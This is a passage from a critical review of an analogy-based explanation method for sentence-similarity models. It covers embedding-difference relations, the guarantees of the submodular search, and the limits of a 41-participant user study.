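The soccer example is puzzling for the same reason. Without the diversity term, the method chose the stream pair in both orders, but the values of $D$ for the two orders must add up to 2. Both can be low enough to be chosen only if both are near 1, and then the direction of the pair has little to do with the input. Perhaps the code ignores order, although the formula depends on it. Taking the smaller $D$ of the two orders would solve the problem, and $\delta_{\min}$ already does this.

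Differences between sentence embeddings may not represent relations at all. The idea that they do comes from word embeddings, where the difference between "jump" and "jumped" points in a similar direction to the difference between "walk" and "walked". Fournier and Dunbar (2021) report in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that the effect is weak even for words.

Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, tested many sentence encoders, including two versions of the universal sentence encoder. They took the difference between two sentences, added it to a third, and checked whether the nearest remaining sentence was the right one. The results for the universal sentence encoder depend heavily on the type of relation:

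| Relation | Example | Simpler version | Transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | one city / 6 cities | 88% | 89% |
| Semantic | Havana / Cuba | 15% | 28% |
| Entailment | dicing / cutting an onion | 25% | 16% |
| Negation | no man / a man frying a tortilla | 14% | 2% |

For entailment and negation, the encoder had to pick the right sentence from a short list that included altered copies of it. The example list has six entries, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The test isn't identical to AbE's direction term, which compares two differences without searching for a sentence. Still, if AbE uses this encoder for $\phi$, it probably detects changes in grammar much better than changes in meaning.

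Newer encoders do well on simple substitutions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and changed only the subject. When they made the same change in different sentences, the differences in ModernBERT's embeddings had an average cosine of 0.89. They attribute this to an embedding being roughly a sum of parts, one for each word in its grammatical role, so that whatever two sentences share cancels in the subtraction. This explanation fits the change from men to boys, but it is little help with a relation like "adds some background", where the added words differ every time.

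Other relations may not have a fixed direction. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, model negation, politeness and turning a statement into a condition as rotations, so the direction of the change depends on the starting sentence. Their predicted embeddings of negated sentences had an average cosine of 0.788 with the real ones. It is hard to say how much the rotation contributes, since the embedding of a negated sentence is often close to that of the original anyway. But if they are right, comparing raw differences between sentences on unrelated subjects will miss some negations.

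Readers also cannot inspect a direction in an embedding. Hüllermeier's manager can see that the difference is 100 articles, but AbE's user has to guess what two pairs have in common. Hüllermeier had recommended selecting meaningful features rather than building embeddings for this reason. Ramamurthy and colleagues find that direction similarity captures wording and phrasing well in their sentences, and suggest that others develop measures for particular kinds of analogy.

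### Is the search efficient?

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that their formula is submodular and conclude that good analogies can be found efficiently. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a set never raises the function's value by more than adding the same item to a subset of that set.

The proof compares adding a new pair $w$ to a set $S$ of chosen pairs with adding it to a larger set $T$ that contains $S$. The distance and direction terms add the same amount in both cases, since they depend only on $w$ and the input. The diversity term subtracts a sum of squares over the pairs already chosen. Because $T$ contains every pair in $S$, the sum subtracted for $T$ is at least as large. Adding $w$ to $T$ therefore raises the total by no more than adding it to $S$.

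This does not make the search easy. Algorithms can minimize a submodular function efficiently when the set may have any size, but here it must have exactly $k$ members. The well-known guarantee for greedy algorithms doesn't help either, because it applies to maximizing certain submodular functions, not minimizing them.

The paper describes a cited method as coming within a factor of $\sqrt{k/\ln k}$ of the best solution in time proportional to $k^{4.5}$, where $k$ is the number of analogies. For three analogies the factor would be 1.65. But the theorem in Svitkina and Fleischer's *Submodular Approximation* (2010) uses $n$, the number of candidates, in place of $k$. For 1,500 candidates, $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ is about 14, and the full factor is five times that, or about 72. The number of iterations grows as $n^{4.5}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{14}$. The theorem also guarantees only half the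 required number of items.

It also requires a function that is never negative, and this one can be negative. Each sentence pair adds at most 2, so all 1,500 together add at most 3,000. If $\delta_{\min}$ is typically around 1, the diversity term subtracts about $0.01 \times 1{,}500^2 = 22{,}500$. Svitkina and Fleischer show that no algorithm can do much better for submodular functions in general without an enormous number of evaluations, although this particular function may be easier.

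The group did not run that method and knew of no software for it. With the terms computed beforehand, their greedy search found ten analogies on the sentence data in 8 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for ProtoDash. They state no guarantee for the greedy search.

Research on search engines is a closer match. A search for "jaguar" should return good pages about the car, the animal and the football team, so the engine maximizes quality plus the sum of the distances between results. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (Borodin, Jain and colleagues, 2012) proves that a greedy method achieves at least half the best possible value if it halves the weight of quality when choosing and the distances obey the triangle inequality. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces* (Abbasi Zadeh and Ghadiri, 2015) extends this to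 distances for which a direct route can be up to $\alpha$ times as long as a detour, with a guarantee of $1/(2\alpha)$ of the best possible value.

For sentences, $\delta_{\min}^2$ behaves like the fourth power of an ordinary distance. A direct route of length 2 counts as $2^4 = 16$ and two steps of length 1 count as 2 in total, so $\alpha$ is 8 and the guarantee is one sixteenth of the best total. Quality must also be nonnegative, whereas AbE has costs. Subtracting each cost from 2 fixes this but makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Even a guarantee of half the best total would allow an average cost of about 1 per pair, which is worse than the cost of 0.75 for a pair with an unrelated direction and a distance that is off by 0.5.

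A simpler argument works better because the diversity weight is so small. With black-box distances between 0 and 1, $\delta_{\min}^2$ is at most 4. Three analogies form six ordered pairs, so the diversity term is at most $0.01 \times 6 \times 4 = 0.24$. The greedy search passes over a candidate with a lower penalty only when the diversity bonus makes up for the difference, so its total is never higher than the sum of the three lowest penalties. No set can have a total more than 0.24 below that sum, so the greedy result is within 0.24 of the best possible, or 0.08 per analogy, which is equivalent to a difference of 0.16 in the direction cosine. For ten analogies the bound grows to 3.6, or 0.36 each. Trying every combination of three would find the exact optimum, as Borodin and colleagues note for problems of this kind, but with 1,500 candidates it would mean checking about 561 million sets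 for each explanation.

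## What 41 people could predict from the explanations

An analogy can match the model's distance closely even if no reader can see what it has to do with the input. Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore also asked 41 people to predict the model's judgments from the explanations, a standard way to test whether explanations work. The researchers recruited mostly people with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, because earlier research had found that most users of such explanations have these backgrounds.

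The survey used ten sentence pairs from the test set. Participants had to predict whether the model would rate each pair as similar (a distance of up to 0.25), somewhat similar (0.25 to 0.75) or dissimilar (above 0.75), or answer "can't say". Four of the pairs were similar, four somewhat similar and two dissimilar, in line with the dataset. Half the pairs had sentences of up to about ten words, and the rest had sentences of around 20.

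Each pair appeared with three of five methods, drawn at random, which made 30 questions. FbFull and FbDiag supplied important words, while AbE and the two baselines, DirSim and ProtoDash, supplied analogies. Participants did not know which method had produced an explanation. Everyone answered questions on all five methods, because giving each person only one would have left about eight people per method.

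### Two questions about one pair

Questions 28 and 29 both concern the pair about what "it depends" on. Its distance is 0.44, so the right answer is "somewhat similar".

Question 28 used a feature-based explanation. Participants read that the sentences "appear somewhat similar" and that "want" and "going" were the most important differences.

Question 29 showed three analogies from AbE, all of which the model had labelled "somewhat similar". In the first, one runner prefers to run the second half of a race faster and another would "go for a slightly slower first half". The second pairs two reports that the pound had risen against the dollar, and the third pairs two versions of a quotation from someone crying and yelling at a man.

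So participants could see the right answer both times. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues included the labels on the analogies because participants could not otherwise have learned how the model judges sentences, and because a real user would have the labels too. But the researchers consider the second and third analogies less appropriate than the first, and the labels on those two reveal the answer just as well.

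### The results

Participants were right more than 80% of the time with AbE. They did slightly worse with FbFull, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods were significantly ahead of ProtoDash and FbDiag, the next best. These are the p-values from paired t-tests:

| | Against ProtoDash | Against FbDiag |
|---|---|---|
| AbE | $1.66 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.28 \times 10^{-9}$ |
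| FbFull | $2.92 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.36 \times 10^{-5}$ |

AbE and FbFull also led on short and long sentences separately, but the order of the others changed. DirSim came third on short sentences and last on long ones, while FbDiag did the reverse. The group suggests that the model's distances match intuition for short sentences, while for long ones it helps to know a few key words. That may be right, but each method had only about three questions of each length, so one or two odd questions could have produced the same pattern.

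### How much did people copy?

Each feature explanation stated a category. FbFull's predicted distances for sentences are nearly identical to the model's, so its category was almost certain to be correct, and anyone who always copied it would have scored close to 100%. FbDiag's distances are less accurate, so it puts more pairs in the wrong category. FbFull could therefore have beaten FbDiag even if nobody had looked at the words.

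FbFull and FbDiag gave conflicting explanations for one pair of sentences, one advising people to read a lot and the other to create a portfolio site. The explanation in question 23 described the sentences as dissimilar, and the one in question 24 described them as somewhat similar, so at least one explanation was wrong.

Some participants said they copied their answers from the explanations. One wrote, "I just follow what the explanation said about similarity", reasoning that the task was to predict the model and that the explanations were presumably faithful to it. The same person said the analogies had helped them understand the model's judgments, but the keywords had not. Another reported "skipping the problem and just clicking whatever the explanation said". Not everyone can have done this, or FbFull would probably have done better than AbE.

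AbE gives the answer away less directly. It looks for pairs at about the same distance as the input, so they tend to have the input's label. Three of its questions can be identified because the paper prints the same analogies elsewhere, and in all three the majority label is the right answer:

| Input pair | Right answer | AbE's labels | Labels in the baselines' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer on the beach | Similar | Similar (all three) | Similar, dissimilar, somewhat similar; similar, somewhat similar, somewhat similar |
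| Dolphin scheme | Similar | Similar, somewhat similar, similar | (no question) |
| "It depends" | Somewhat similar | Somewhat similar (all three) | Dissimilar, somewhat similar, similar |

(The "dissimilar" in the soccer row belongs to the man with the gun and the boy with the toy phone. Their distance is 0.726, which should count as "somewhat similar".)

Ramamurthy and colleagues anticipated this objection. They calculated that following the majority label would have given 40% accuracy, far below what participants achieved with AbE. But that figure pools the questions for all three analogy methods. In four of these 18 questions the three labels all differed, so there was no majority to follow, and at least two of those four were for the baselines. The objection depends on how well the majority label does on AbE's questions alone, and the three in the table suggest that it does very well.

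Their other reply is stronger. In six questions, all three analogies had the same label. Participants chose that label only 43.2% of the time overall, and 71.2% of the time when the analogies came from AbE. By the paper's count, two of the six were AbE's, so agreement on the other four must have been about 29%. People usually rejected the baselines' unanimous labels, and they did not always accept AbE's. (The count for AbE should be at least three. One input pair had three analogy questions, one from each method, and all of them had unanimous labels.)

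That input pair also lowers the agreement figure. One of its sentences is about basing an answer on what you want, and the other is about having to work within a given process. The analogies were all "somewhat similar" in one of the pair's three questions and all "dissimilar" in the other two, so anyone who gave the same answer each time had to disagree with the analogies at least once. One participant thought the two sentences looked dissimilar but answered "somewhat similar" because all the analogies were.

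Participants seem to have combined the labels with their own judgment, but the study can't show how much they relied on each. Repeating the study without the stated categories would show what the words contribute. For the analogies, two participants usefully suggested showing one example of each category. This would show where the model draws its boundaries without revealing the answer, although it conflicts with AbE's aim of matching the input's distance.

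Some participants found that the analogies gave them more information to work with. Others preferred the important words because they were brief, and had trouble seeing how the longer examples related to the input. A few wanted both kinds of explanation.

### Guessing without help, and easy questions

The study had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show how much any of the methods helped. Many people would probably call the two soccer sentences similar without any help. The group says the model's judgments match intuition on the short sentences, which implies that unaided guesses would often be right.

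Each method also had only about six questions, and the methods did not all cover the same sentences. The soccer pair, for example, had three analogy questions and no feature question. A method that happened to get easier pairs would score higher. The very small p-values are evidence that other people would give similar results on the same 30 questions, but not that the results would be similar with other sentences.

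The effect could be large. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024), 280 people judged whether 14 skin lesions were malignant. Before they had any help, between 4% and 86% of them were right, depending on the image, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With random assignment, two methods share three of their six sentence pairs on average. If sentence pairs vary as much as the lesions did, chance differences in which pairs each method gets would give the difference between two equally good methods a standard deviation of about 9 points. Using more sentence pairs would reduce this variation, but recruiting more participants would not.

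Another concern is that the three questions about a pair follow one another on the printed form. By the time participants reached AbE's analogies for the dolphin scheme, they had already read in two feature explanations that the sentences were similar. Ramamurthy and colleagues randomized the order of the methods to reduce order effects, but participants could still carry an answer over to the next question about the same sentences.

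### Analogies and examples in other studies

In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of analogy, which compares a technical statement with something familiar. They collected 600 of these from 100 crowd workers, including one that likens diagnosing prostate cancer from certain glands to recognizing a unicorn by its horn. Experts tended to find an analogy more helpful when they also rated it highly on qualities such as simplicity and how well the relations on its two sides matched.

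In the 2024 study, such analogies did not improve decisions. Participants first judged each lesion alone, then saw the advice of an AI system that was right on 10 of the 14 images, and could change their answer. They were in one of five groups:

| What accompanied the advice | Accuracy | Accuracy where the person had first disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 50% |
| Medical concepts in the image | 64% | 49% |
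| Concepts and how strongly each counts | 65% | 65% |
| The same, plus analogies | 62% | 51% |
| The same, with analogies on request | 63% | 55% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When people had first disagreed with the AI, a plain statement of how strongly each concept counted helped, but adding an analogy removed most of the benefit. One participant complained that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet". About a quarter of those who always saw analogies found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for them.

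The study by He and colleagues is only indirect evidence about AbE, because analogies such as "a beak is a definite sign of a bird" restate how strong the evidence is and add nothing about the AI system, whereas AbE shows what the model did with other sentences. But people in that study who considered the analogies helpful trusted the system more without relying on it any differently. The favorable comments in the sentence study should therefore count for less than the accuracy figures.

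AbE's analogies are perhaps closer to ordinary explanation by example, which people tend to like. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 11 participants described examples as an easy and fast way to compare cases. However, the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples often increased reliance on incorrect predictions. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), examples helped people judge correct classifications in an unfamiliar field but did not help them identify incorrect ones.

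The study with 41 people did not test whether the explanations help users spot the model's errors, since participants only had to predict its answers. Analogies might sometimes reveal an error. For example, two reports about the pound describe much the same thing, but the model puts them 0.55 apart. One says that the pound "flexed its muscle against the dollar", and Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues think the model did not capture the idiom's meaning. A careful user might notice this, but the survey presented the pair only as a "somewhat similar" example.

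### A later case against such explanations

Dhurandhar later co-authored a much more skeptical paper. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues against explaining opaque models to users after the fact, particularly where the stakes are high. It recommends instead that experts in the field check a system's outputs and certify its performance, and that tools like LIME be kept for developers. Dhurandhar is one of 49 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of his own views on any particular method.

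Their central argument is about explanations that use a simpler stand-in model, like the one FbFull fits to each pair. If the stand-in reproduces the original completely and faithfully, they argue, the original was never really opaque and needs no stand-in. If it does not, they argue that another model is needed to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is weak, because one can measure the gap between the two models without explaining it. An approximation with a known error can still be useful if the error was measured on the cases people care about.

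Afroogh and colleagues cite a finding that people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. This is a good reason to test, as the 2022 study did, whether people can predict a model instead of asking whether they trust it. It is also a reason to include placebos, such as random sentence pairs with AbE's labels, which would have shown how much of AbE's 80% came from the analogies themselves.
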